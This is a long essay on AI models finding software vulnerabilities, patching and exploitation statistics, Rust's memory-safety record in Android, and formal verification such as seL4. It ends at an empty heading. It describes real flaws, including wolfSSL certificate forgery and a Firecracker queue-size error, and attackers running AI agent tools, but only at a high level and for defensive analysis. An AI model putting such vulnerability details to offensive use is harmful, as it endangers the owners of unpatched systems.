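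Outsiders are less impressed by the findings they can judge. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of one set of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same set that way. By May, Anthropic's hired reviewers had also lowered many of Claude's ratings, so the model seems to overstate severity. Anthropic counted 94.2% of findings as real by November, but that figure includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

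### Record patches, slow installation

Large vendors have meanwhile released unprecedented numbers of patches. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July 2026 update and credited AI for the increase, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Oracle's July update fixed 1,449, up from 309 a year earlier. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand in October. The kernel figure is not comparable with the others because the project gives a catalogue number to almost any fix that might affect security.

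Part of the surge comes from how flaws are recorded. CIS's *Security Stagflation* cites a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 published vulnerabilities for 2026, and VulnCheck had already counted 93,450 by 9 November. The forecasters attributed the growth partly to AI, but also to many more advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub and to VulnCheck, which was assigning numbers to a backlog of older flaws.

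Owners have not sped up their patching to match. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, about twice Verizon's 43. The two figures come from different sets of organisations, so they don't show that patching has slowed, but neither is fast. In mid-2026, 46% of the flaws that attackers were actively exploiting dated from 2025 or earlier, according to Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026).

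Suppose an attacker finds a flaw on the day its maintainers receive a report of it. If the patch takes two weeks and installation takes another 87 days, the exploit stays usable for about 100 days. An attacker who gains two exploits a month would then have nearly seven usable exploits at any time, compared with nearly four if installation took Verizon's figure of 43 days. This estimate is rough because it adds an average to a median, and it leaves out any time the report waited for review.

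Owners don't have to install every patch at once. Attackers have used only a small share of published flaws, as *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also describes. CISA now recommends patching in as little as three days when there are signs such as active exploitation or exposure to the internet. Prioritizing patches this way works as long as attackers stay selective. If exploits become easy enough to develop, attackers may use flaws that used to be too much trouble, and past exploitation will be a worse guide to what to patch first.

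### How a mean can be minus seven days

Patching also comes too late for some flaws. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a finding by Google's security firm Mandiant that the mean time-to-exploit, measured from a patch's release to the first known attack, has fallen to minus seven days. The value is negative for a zero-day that attackers used before the patch came out.

A mean can be negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers first exploited four flaws 5, 10, 15 and 20 days after the patch, and a fifth 85 days before it, the mean would be −7 days, although four of the five owners would have had time to act and the median would be 10 days. Czarniak may be right that attackers "often" strike a week before a patch exists, but that doesn't follow from the mean alone. The figure does indicate that some attackers had working exploits long before anyone could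 install a fix.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its list of known exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23% of them on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. VulnCheck measures from the flaw's entry in the public catalogue and Mandiant measures from the patch, so both results can be right. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) describes much faster attacks on servers that run the company's software. Of 332 exploited flaws, attackers tried to exploit 36% within a day of publication and 85% within a month. An owner who takes 87 days to patch would therefore fix most of these flaws after attacks had begun.

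### Discovery compared with real attacks

Exploitation grew much more slowly than discovery in early 2026. Garrity found that published vulnerabilities grew 45% over the previous six months, while known exploited vulnerabilities grew only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. They had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for vulnerabilities in general. Garrity concluded that the evidence did not support the more alarming claims about AI discovery.

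This is good evidence about flaws that defenders found and published, but much weaker evidence about flaws that attackers find. A flaw enters the AI-assisted group only when its finder takes credit, which criminals and spies don't do. If an attacker used a model to find a zero-day and a victim later noticed the attack, VulnCheck would count the flaw as exploited but couldn't know that AI had found it. Garrity also cautions that evidence of exploitation often surfaces late, and the strongest models arrived only in April and May.

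The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers use agent programs originally written for authorised security testing, and run them on cheap open models or through access bought from illegal resellers. One of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

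None of the weaknesses was new, and the NCSC thinks that established good practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks. The tools search faster and more thoroughly than people do, so they quickly find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface that might have gone unnoticed for years. For now they are also noisy and easy to detect. This pattern fits the NCSC's earlier forecast that AI would almost certainly increase attacks on unpatched systems by 2027.

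The attacks seen so far are mainly a reason to install patches and fix configurations sooner. They are weak evidence about the attackers who most threaten model weights, because a state with a private supply of zero-days does not need Artex, and its operations are the least likely to appear in an agency's incident reports.

### Whether defenders can exhaust the supply

Patching would eventually win if programs had a limited number of flaws and defenders could fix them all. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla examined how often people reported vulnerabilities in several operating systems. If flaws were running out, reports about any given version should become rarer as it aged, but he found no clear sign that they did. He argued that if there are very many flaws, an attacker is unlikely to rediscover the one a defender has just found. Fixing it then prevents few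 future attacks, while publishing it endangers everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years and traced each reported flaw back to the version that introduced it. This let them separate old code from new, so that flaws in new code would not hide progress on the old. Reports of flaws that had been there from the start became rarer, but slowly, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. These flaws made up 62% of all those reported during the study.

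In 2026, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that had been present for most of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. A fall in reported flaws can mean that few are left, or only that current methods have found most of the flaws they can.

The same pattern appeared faster in Firefox. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025. Mythos Preview then helped Mozilla find the 271 vulnerabilities that it fixed in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase. Even so, nobody could have inferred from the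 22 found two releases earlier how many flaws remained. A falling count in the same code, even as models improve, would be better evidence that the flaws are running out.

Even a thorough clean-up can leave an attacker with a usable flaw. Suppose defenders fix 90% of the flaws in a system, and an attacker has independently found ten. The chance that defenders have fixed all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one remains is about 65%. To get this below 5%, defenders would have to fix about 99.5% of the flaws. If they fix 90% but the system's owner installs only 80% of the patches, each of the attacker's flaws has a 72% chance of being closed, and the chance that at least one still works rises to 96%.

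This result depends heavily on the assumption that attackers find flaws independently of defenders. Two people who run similar models on the same code will tend to find the same flaws. If defenders have fixed 99% of the flaws that the attacker's tools can find, the chance that at least one of the ten survives drops to about 10%, even if defenders have fixed only 90% of flaws overall. But if the attacker has a better model, or a method that defenders haven't tried, defenders might have fixed only half of the flaws the attacker can find, and the chance that at least one of the ten survives would rise to 99.9%.

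Overlap among defenders is growing. A member of the Linux kernel's security team, writing in the discussion under LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), said that reports had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day, and that different people were now reporting the same bug every day, which had never happened before. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,650 in two months, though some may be flaws that Anthropic itself reported twice. VulnCheck counts the duplicates against Glasswing, and they do waste maintainers' time, but they are a good sign for depletion, because defenders who keep finding each other's flaws have a better chance of finding an attacker's.

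Ecologists use the same idea to count fish. If two independent searches each find 100 flaws and 20 are the same, each search found about a fifth of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 500, with 320 not yet found. If 80 are the same, the estimate is only about 125. Real searches tend to find the same easy flaws, so this method will underestimate the total.

The best case for defenders is that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four to seven months, and an attacker who uses one will mostly find flaws that a closed model could have found earlier. This head start helps only if the patch is in place before the attacker finds the flaw. Mozilla probably patches in time, but the open-source projects in Glasswing mostly have not, since they had patched at most 40% of May's reports by November. The head start also helps little against a state that has comparable models of its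 own.

### New code refills the supply

Programmers keep adding flaws while defenders remove them. Suppose a codebase has 1,000 flaws, defenders remove half of the existing flaws each year, and new code adds 100 a year. The total falls to 600 after one year and 400 after two, then levels off at 200, where removals equal additions. If developers use AI to write three times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the total levels off at 600.

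It is unclear whether AI-written code has as many flaws per line as human-written code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues had GitHub's Copilot, an early coding assistant, complete programs in 89 situations chosen because security mistakes are common in them. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. Because of that choice, and because current models are far better at programming, the figure is weak evidence about today's code. Even if AI-written code has fewer flaws per line, the total number of flaws could rise if the amount of code grows fast enough.

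Developers can also use models to check code before they release it. According to one participant in the LWN discussion, the kernel developer Andrew Morton has been trying to require review by an AI tool, Sashiko, for changes to the kernel's memory management. The security-team member suspected that people were already reporting kernel bugs faster than others were writing them. If so, the backlog of bugs will eventually shrink, though he expected "a huge mess" for a few years first.

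Software for building and running AI is a less encouraging case, because much of it is new and has wide access to other systems. Garrity counted 28 known exploited vulnerabilities in AI products in the first half of 2026, including flaws in tools that build models and in platforms that spread work across many machines. Attackers who broke into LangFlow, one of these products, stole credentials and tried to move into other systems.

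### Who gains from the same tools

Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. Developers can run a model on their code before release, when attackers can't yet see it, and any flaw they remove then never needs a public report or a patch. The NCSC's annual report also argues that defenders have a structural advantage, because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. Both expect a dangerous period before defenders benefit, and the NCSC adds that realising the advantage will take investment and clear direction.

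David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers can use AI more freely in the meantime. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, he starts from researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* Chismon's point that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, since an exploit either works or doesn't. A defender's agent often has no such signal. It also acts on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Somebody has to weigh each action and answer for it, whereas an attacker whose attempt fails can usually try again.

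Anthropic's argument is strongest for code that developers can test and release themselves, and Chismon's for networks already in use. A developer can rerun the tests after a fix to see whether anything broke, but a hospital or power company has to find out on equipment it can't easily switch off. Better models will therefore probably improve new releases sooner than they improve systems already in service, and attackers can keep using old flaws until owners replace or update the software that contains them.

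## Memory-safe languages: what they prevent and what has been measured

Replacing a program removes its old flaws, but new code in the same language will usually contain new flaws of the same kinds. A memory-safe language avoids this for memory errors by checking each use of memory, either before the program can run or while it runs.

It has to prevent both spatial errors, such as the login program's overflow, and temporal errors, such as a use after free.

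### Checks while the program runs

Java, Go, Python and JavaScript record each array's length and check every index against it. If a program tries to read past the end, Java, Go and Python raise an error, while JavaScript returns the placeholder value `undefined`. Either way, the program never reaches the neighbouring memory. To prevent temporal errors, these languages release memory automatically instead of leaving it to the programmer. A garbage collector, which runs as part of the program, finds the data the program can still reach and releases only the rest.

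The garbage collector uses processor time and extra memory, and it may pause the program at a bad moment. Most business software can tolerate this, but an operating-system kernel, a hypervisor or the controller of a power switch often can't. Such programs also need direct control over memory, which these languages don't provide. C and C++ therefore remained the usual choice for some of the software where a memory error does the most damage.

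### Checks before the program runs

Rust doesn't need a garbage collector because its compiler works out in advance when to release memory. Every value has one owner, usually a variable, and the program releases the value's memory when the block of code containing that variable ends. Assigning the value to a second variable makes the second one the owner, and the compiler rejects any later use of the first. A program therefore can't release the same memory twice.

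Code can also borrow a value through a reference, without becoming its owner. At any moment a value may have any number of read-only references, or a single reference that allows changes, but not both. No reference may outlive the value it points to. The compiler rejects this fragment:

```rust
let mut names = vec![String::from("Ada")];
let first = &names[0];
names.push(String::from("Grace"));
println!("{first}");
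```

The first line creates a list with one name, and `first` borrows the list to read that name. Adding a second name with `push` requires a reference that allows changes, but `first` is still in use because the last line prints it.

The rule prevents a use after free. If the list has no room for another name, `push` moves the contents to a larger piece of memory and releases the old one, which would leave `first` pointing at released memory. The equivalent C++ program compiles, and similar code works whenever the list has spare room, so tests can easily miss the error. The Rust fragment also compiles if its last line is removed, because nothing then uses `first` after the list changes.

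Rust catches most spatial errors at run time, much as Java does, by stopping the program when an index is out of range. The borrowing rules also keep two threads from changing the same data at once without coordination. According to Wallach, safe Rust also eliminates type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another. He considers Rust competitive with C in speed and memory use.

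The compiler can't verify the safety of every correct program. For example, a driver has to write to particular hardware addresses, and the compiler can't check a library written in C. Rust lets programmers mark such code as unsafe, which allows them to use raw memory addresses and call unchecked functions. The other checks stay on, but the programmer must verify whatever the compiler can't. Programmers usually wrap a small amount of unsafe code in a function that the rest of the program cannot misuse.

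### Android's record

The best-known measurements come from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that memory errors had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. Google's developers had written little Rust for Android before 2023, but by 2025 they were adding slightly more Rust than C++.

The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so their share didn't fall just because other flaws became more common. Rust doesn't account for the whole drop, since Google was also fixing old code and adding mitigations during those years.

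Vander Stoep's comparison of vulnerability densities is stronger evidence about the language itself. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. He puts the historical density for Android's C and C++ at around 1,000 per million lines. The ratio is 5,000, which he reports cautiously as "more than 1000x".

One flaw is very little evidence, but chance alone can't explain a gap this large. If flaws occur at random at a steady rate, finding one in 5 million lines gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. Even at the top of that range, Rust's density would be about 900 times lower.

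The bigger doubts are about whether the two numbers are comparable. Vander Stoep doesn't explain how Google arrived at 1,000 memory errors per million lines of C++. At that density, 5 million lines would contain 5,000 errors, more than twenty times the number Android recorded in 2019. The figure presumably includes flaws found over many years, while most of the Rust had been in use for less than three. The Rust code may also have had less fuzzing and less attention from outside researchers, because people expected to find little there. Google's programmers chose which components to write in Rust, so the two bodies of code do different jobs.

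These biases would have to be enormous to cancel the result. If the difference in age inflated the ratio tenfold, and differences in scrutiny and type of code inflated it another tenfold, Rust would still be 50 times better.

By the same figures, even unsafe Rust has far fewer known memory errors than C. About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is unsafe. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory errors, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests three reasons: the compiler still applies most of its checks inside unsafe code, programmers can reason about each small block separately, and reviewers examine these blocks more closely.

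The single flaw, CVE-2025-48530, was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images. Google fixed it before any public release. It wouldn't have been exploitable on most phones, because Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages, and a program that touches a guard page crashes. Some manufacturers replace Scudo, so Google still gave the flaw a CVE number to make sure the fix went out. The guard pages also helped Google notice the flaw, but the crash reports didn't clearly show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the response.

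### Whether Rust slows programmers down

Organizations tend to reject security measures that delay releases, so Google's data on development speed may affect adoption as much as its data on flaws. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in code review. Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Withdrawing a change can hold up other teams and lead to a formal investigation.

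The comparison covers only Google's Android developers, many of whom write both languages, so differences in skill probably don't explain much of the gap. The type of work might, because adding a clean new component is easier than changing fifteen-year-old C++ that many other components depend on, and Vander Stoep doesn't separate the two. The figures are good evidence that Rust doesn't slow down a team that already knows it. They provide little evidence about a team that is still learning, and Vander Stoep attributes part of the faster review after 2023 to growing expertise.

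### The record since 2025

Google does not seem to have updated the share of memory errors for 2026, but the total number of flaws has clearly grown. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single monthly update with nearly as many fixes as there were memory errors in all of 2019. The worst of the flaws let an attacker run code remotely without the user doing anything.

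Google's estimate for Rust also predates the AI models that found decades-old flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg. Bae (2026), in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, reports that researchers at Microsoft used AI agents to find memory errors in Rust's own `core` and `std` libraries, which almost every Rust program uses and experts have reviewed for years. Ordinary safe code could trigger some of these errors.

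Android's Rust code therefore likely contains more than one memory error, but probably not enough to erase its advantage over C and C++. If current models found 50 in the same 5 million lines, the density would be 10 per million lines, still a hundredth of Google's figure for those languages.

### Rust outside Google

Publicly available Rust packages look much worse. *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026) reports that Rust's Secure Code Working Group has collected more than 900 known vulnerabilities in public Rust code, and that fuzzing has found at least 360 bugs. Earlier studies summarised in *RustMizan* (2026) found that memory and concurrency problems made up almost two-thirds of reported issues in Rust programs.

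These numbers conflict with Android's less than they seem to. The 900 vulnerabilities come from a huge collection of packages, and nobody can calculate their density without a line count. The two-thirds figure is a share of reported flaws, so it would be high even if Rust programs had very few flaws of any kind.

Reporting conventions also affect bug counts. Rust developers generally treat a library as flawed if safe code could cause a memory error by calling it, even when no known program does so. By that standard, much of C's standard library would count as flawed. The bugs found by fuzzing probably include many cases in which a program simply stopped, as Rust programs do when a check fails.

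Some of the difference is probably real, though. Google reviews unsafe code closely, trains its developers to write it and runs that code with a hardened allocator. A volunteer's package may have none of these protections. Android's record therefore shows what Rust can achieve in a disciplined organisation, and a company that builds its software from public packages should expect worse results.

Rust is also moving into code where a memory error would be especially useful to an attacker. Vander Stoep reports that Android's version of the Linux kernel now includes its first production driver in Rust, and that Chromium now uses Rust instead of C++ to read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts. He also describes work on firmware, which has high privileges and often can't use the mitigations that protect other software. These projects are evidence that Rust can work in such components, but he gives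 no vulnerability rates for them, so they don't yet show whether it has made the components safer.

### A flaw in a memory-safe virtual machine monitor

A virtual machine monitor gives each virtual machine, or guest, simulated disks and network cards, and helps isolate it from other guests on the same computer. Cloud companies rely on these monitors to separate customers who don't trust each other. Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview found a memory error in a monitor written in a memory-safe language. A malicious guest could use the error to write outside the permitted memory of the monitor's process on the host. The error was in an unsafe operation. Monitors can't avoid such operations because they have to access hardware through raw memory addresses. An attacker could easily use the error to crash the monitor, but Mythos Preview failed to build an exploit that took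 control of the host.

Carlini and colleagues did not name the program, but it was probably Firecracker, Amazon's open-source monitor, which is written in Rust. On the same day, AWS announced in *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) that Firecracker had a flaw of the same kind, and thanked Anthropic for reporting it. AWS said the flaw affected none of its own services. The faulty component is off by default, and an attacker would have needed further unusual conditions to run code on the host.

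The guest and the monitor exchange data through queues in shared memory, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard describes the flaw as a queue size that the guest could still change after the device had started. Unsafe code is sound only if its assumptions hold, and the unsafe code here apparently relied on the size staying fixed. Other code, which may have been safe by the compiler's rules, let the size change. Reviewers therefore have to check both the 4% of lines marked unsafe and any code those lines depend on.

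QEMU, a widely used monitor written in C, had a similar flaw. Its virtio code could accept a queue size larger than the memory it had set aside, which let a guest cause out-of-bounds reads and writes. Rust evidently didn't prevent this kind of mistake where the program handles raw memory. Its advantage is that most of a Rust program never handles raw memory, whereas any line of QEMU might.

### C libraries and the compiler

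Many Rust programs call C libraries, which run in the same memory as the Rust code. An overflow in a library can overwrite the Rust program's data, and Rust's ownership rules cannot prevent it. Anthropic's dashboard lists a critical use-after-free in OpenSSL, and a Rust program that called the affected function would have been as exposed as a C program. The dashboard also lists a use-after-free in a Rust file in Suricata, a network monitor written in both C and Rust.

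The compiler and the standard library belong to the trusted computing base of every Rust program. A compiler bug can let through code that breaks the language's safety rules, or translate correct code wrongly. A flaw in either is still preferable to memory errors scattered across thousands of programs. Once the Rust project fixes its library, developers can remove the flaw by rebuilding their programs with the new version, though owners then have to install the result.

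Wallach points to another gap at the hardware level. Attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre extract secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to perform operations, and rewriting all C code in Rust would not stop them.

### The forged certificates

The wolfSSL library, which Anthropic says billions of devices use, encrypts connections and verifies the other side's identity. In March 2026, Claude found that an attacker could forge certificates the library would accept, allowing a fake banking site to pass as the real one. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* traces the flaw to a missing comparison rather than a memory error, although wolfSSL is written in C, a language in which memory errors are common.

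A certificate carries a digital signature from an authority that the device trusts. To check it, the library computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the certificate's contents, and tests whether the signature matches that hash. wolfSSL chose the hash method from a label in the certificate and the signature method from the authority's key, but never checked that the two belonged together. When they didn't, the signature check could run without a hash, so its result no longer depended on the certificate's contents.

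Every memory access in this process was legitimate. A faithful translation into Rust would have compiled and accepted the same forgeries. An author who anticipated the problem could have used Rust to prevent it by defining a fingerprint as a type that can't be empty, so that the compiler would reject any code that tried to check a signature without a fingerprint.

Both Claude and wolfSSL's maintainers rated the flaw critical. The maintainers released a patch 13 days after receiving the report, in a version that fixed 21 security issues, according to heise online's *Security vulnerability*.

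### Whether attackers move to other flaws

If memory errors become scarce, attackers can look for other kinds of flaw, like the one in wolfSSL. Many already do, since memory errors made up only about a third of the flaws exploited in 2025 before a patch was public. The benefit of removing memory errors depends largely on whether other flaws are as plentiful and as useful to attackers.

Finding logic errors used to be harder to automate, because they rarely make a program crash. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview can reliably distinguish what code is supposed to do from what it does. The model found ways to log in without a password, to become an administrator without an account and to delete data remotely. Defenders have no equivalent of AddressSanitizer to confirm such findings, but an attacker can often confirm a login bypass by trying to log in. As Rust makes memory errors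 less common, AI is therefore making it easier for attackers to find other flaws to use.

Anthropic's dashboard gives some idea of how serious the alternatives are. It listed 95 public CVE records on 2 November, a few of which cover the same finding twice. Sorting them by type and software gives a varied picture:

| Software | Memory errors | High or critical | Other flaws | High or critical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
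| Linux and FreeBSD kernels | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| wolfSSL | 6 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Programs in Java, Go, JavaScript, PHP or Ruby | 0 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| All 95 records | 68 | 33 | 27 | 19 |

Overall, 49% of the memory errors were rated high or critical, compared with 70% of the other flaws. This doesn't show that logic errors are generally worse, because Anthropic searched mainly for memory errors and can confirm minor ones automatically, while a minor logic error may not be worth reporting. The numbers for single projects are also very small. Still, the data are some evidence that serious flaws would remain if memory errors were eliminated. In wolfSSL, all six flaws rated high or critical in the records were mistakes in how it checked signatures, certificates or encrypted data, so a perfect defence against memory errors would have removed none of them.

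The kernels show the opposite pattern, which matters because they isolate programs on a shared machine from one another. A memory error in a kernel can give an attacker control of all the software running on it. A logic error usually allows only what the faulty rule permits, such as forging one identity or deleting one file, although a mistake in a login page may give an attacker control of the whole application.

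Vander Stoep also argues that making memory errors rarer strengthens the defences against those that remain, because attackers often use one memory error to get around the defences against another. For example, if an attack needs a usable flaw at each of three independent stages, and the chance of having one is 80% at each, the whole chain is available about 51% of the time. If scarcer memory errors reduce the chance to 40% per stage, the figure drops to about 6%.

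Judging by Android's own numbers, other flaws may have become more common, or at least people may be finding more of them. If the 223 memory errors recorded in 2019 were about 75% of the total, there were roughly 74 flaws of other kinds. If that number had not changed, a share below 20% in 2025 would require no more than 18 memory errors, down from just under 50 in 2024. Such a steep fall is possible, but growth in the other kinds more likely explains at least part of the change. Researchers may have shifted their attention to those flaws, or Android may have had more code to examine. Neither would show that criminals and spies had also shifted to other kinds of flaw.

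Memory-safe code can also fail to keep programs isolated from each other. Anthropic's dashboard lists a flaw in runc, a program written in Go that starts containers, which are lightweight isolated environments for software. A malicious container image could use a misleading file link to write to the host's files. Go's memory checks could not prevent this, because the program wrote to a real file through an ordinary operation. Ruling out such a mistake in advance requires specifying exactly which files a container must never change, then showing that the code prevents those changes.

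## Formal verification: what a proof rules out and what it costs

A proof that runc never writes outside a container's own directories would have to hold for every possible input. Tests can try only some inputs, and a memory-safe language enforces only the rules its designers built in. A proof can cover any rule that someone can state precisely, including those that logic errors break.

### A small verified program

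The copying step that went wrong in the login program could look like this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Copy(input: seq<char>, buffer: array<char>)
  requires |input| <= buffer.Length
  modifies buffer
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |input| ==> buffer[i] == input[i]
{
  var k := 0;
  while k < |input|
    invariant 0 <= k <= |input|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> buffer[i] == input[i]
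  {
    buffer[k] := input[k];
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

Three lines make up the specification. The `requires` line is a precondition, which must be true before the method runs. Here, it requires the input to fit in the buffer. Dafny rejects any call to `Copy` unless it can prove that the input fits, so the programmer has to check the length somewhere before the call. The `ensures` line is a postcondition, which must be true when the method finishes. Here, it requires the buffer to begin with the characters of the input. The `modifies` line limits the method's effects to the buffer, so copying a password can never change the login record.

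The `invariant` lines are part of the proof, and each states something that is true every time the loop begins a new round. Before the first round, `k` is 0, so the second invariant covers no characters and is trivially true. Each round copies one more character and raises `k` by one, which keeps that invariant true. When the loop ends, `k` equals the length of the input, so the invariant is now the same as the postcondition. This argument holds for inputs of any length, which no number of tests could establish.

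A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Tools such as Dafny hand most of the steps to an automatic solver. For harder proofs, people use a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, where they write the argument themselves and a small core program checks it. A language model can safely write a proof because the check is the same whoever wrote it. Checkers can have bugs, as a reader pointed out in the comments on LWN's *Firefox* (2026). Another reader replied that at least one proof assistant can pass finished proofs to a second, independently written checker.

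The specification of `Copy` is incomplete. If one user types a 16-character password and the next user types 5 characters, the last 11 characters of the first password stay in the buffer, where a later mistake could reveal them. Dafny still accepts the program because no postcondition covers the rest of the buffer. If the programmer added a postcondition requiring blanks there, verification would fail until the code cleared the buffer.

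### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of the system that runs with full control of the hardware. It is a microkernel, which keeps this part small by running device drivers and file systems as ordinary programs. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the 2009 version had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Verifying 7,500 of the C lines took 200,000 lines of proof. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines.

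*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a chain of four versions of the kernel. At the top, an abstract specification defines what each operation does but not how. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. Below it are the C code and then the binary, the machine instructions that the processor runs. A refinement proof links each version to the one above it, establishing that the lower version can only behave in ways the upper version allows. If the abstract specification never lets one program write to another's memory without permission, then neither the C code nor the binary does.

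For the last link, which is unusual, an automatic tool compares the compiled kernel with the C code, so the compiler is no longer part of the trusted computing base.

The chain also reduced the work needed for security proofs. The team proved integrity for the short abstract specification, and the refinement proofs showed that it also holds for the C code. Integrity means that no program can change data it has no right to change. This work took 7.4 person-months, roughly a tenth of what the team thought a direct proof would have needed.

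Verification found 144 defects in the C code, in addition to 16 found earlier through student projects and initial work on a version for another processor. Most were simple slips. In one place, for instance, the code compared the interrupt controller's output with the wrong value when checking whether no interrupt was active. Many of the slips could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. An earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, around half of them to fix bugs in the design.

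The seL4 project reports no functional defects in verified code since it finished the first proof in 2009. This is the project's own count, and far fewer people have attacked seL4 than Linux. But the project did find defects in unverified parts of the kernel over the same period, which is good evidence that the proofs made the difference. Outside researchers got a similar result with CompCert, a verified C compiler. They used about six years of processor time trying to make it produce wrong code, and found none of the middle-stage errors that they had found in every other compiler they tested.

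### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the guarantees to hold. About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The kernel must manage the processor's caches properly, and the hardware must behave as the model predicts. Devices that write to memory directly, without going through the processor, must be absent or well behaved. Graphics processors and fast network cards work this way, so this last assumption would take real effort to satisfy in an AI data centre.

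The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow, which the project openly states is false. The proof covers information that one program could leave for another in the kernel's memory, but its model leaves out time. A program can time its own memory accesses to infer which parts of a shared cache another program has used. The proof therefore can't exclude timing attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre.

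The guarantees also depend on the configuration. The project says people have found defects in unverified configurations, such as the multicore version and support for virtual machines on 64-bit Intel processors. Ordinary servers depend on features like these.

### The cost of a proof, and of changing it

Klein and colleagues recorded the effort in some detail:

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---:|
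| Designing and programming the kernel | 2.2 |
| Tools and general methods for the correctness proof | 9.0 |
| Specifications and correctness proof for seL4 itself | 11.5 |
| Proof for an optimised message-passing routine | 0.4 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Proof for the binary | 2.0 |
| Proof for a language that describes system configurations | 2.0 |
| Total | 31.2 |

Proving the kernel correct took about nine times as long as writing it. Much of that time went into research that a second team could reuse, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar new kernel would need 8 person-years, including its correctness proof. Sending a message through the verified routine took 227 processor cycles, only about 10% more than the 206 cycles a similar unverified kernel needed on the same board.

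The effort required for later changes varied widely. Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. One new system call took a day to write and about a week to prove. But a new kind of single-use permission, which added less than 5% to the code, took a person-year because it broke assumptions that many other proofs relied on.

Larger programs are harder still to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the economics of verification, concludes from the little data available that proof effort may grow with the square of the code's size. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4. At that rate, and with 8 person-years for seL4, a proof of Linux would take 4,000² × 8, or 128 million person-years.

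Quadratic scaling is a weak extrapolation from one project, and it assumes that every part of a program can interfere with every other part. If engineers can divide a program into isolated components, they can prove each one separately. Ten components of 10,000 lines each would then take ten times as long to prove as one, while a single program of 100,000 lines would take a hundred times as long. Many components may not need a proof at all if a verified kernel keeps them away from anything important.

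### The HACMS helicopter

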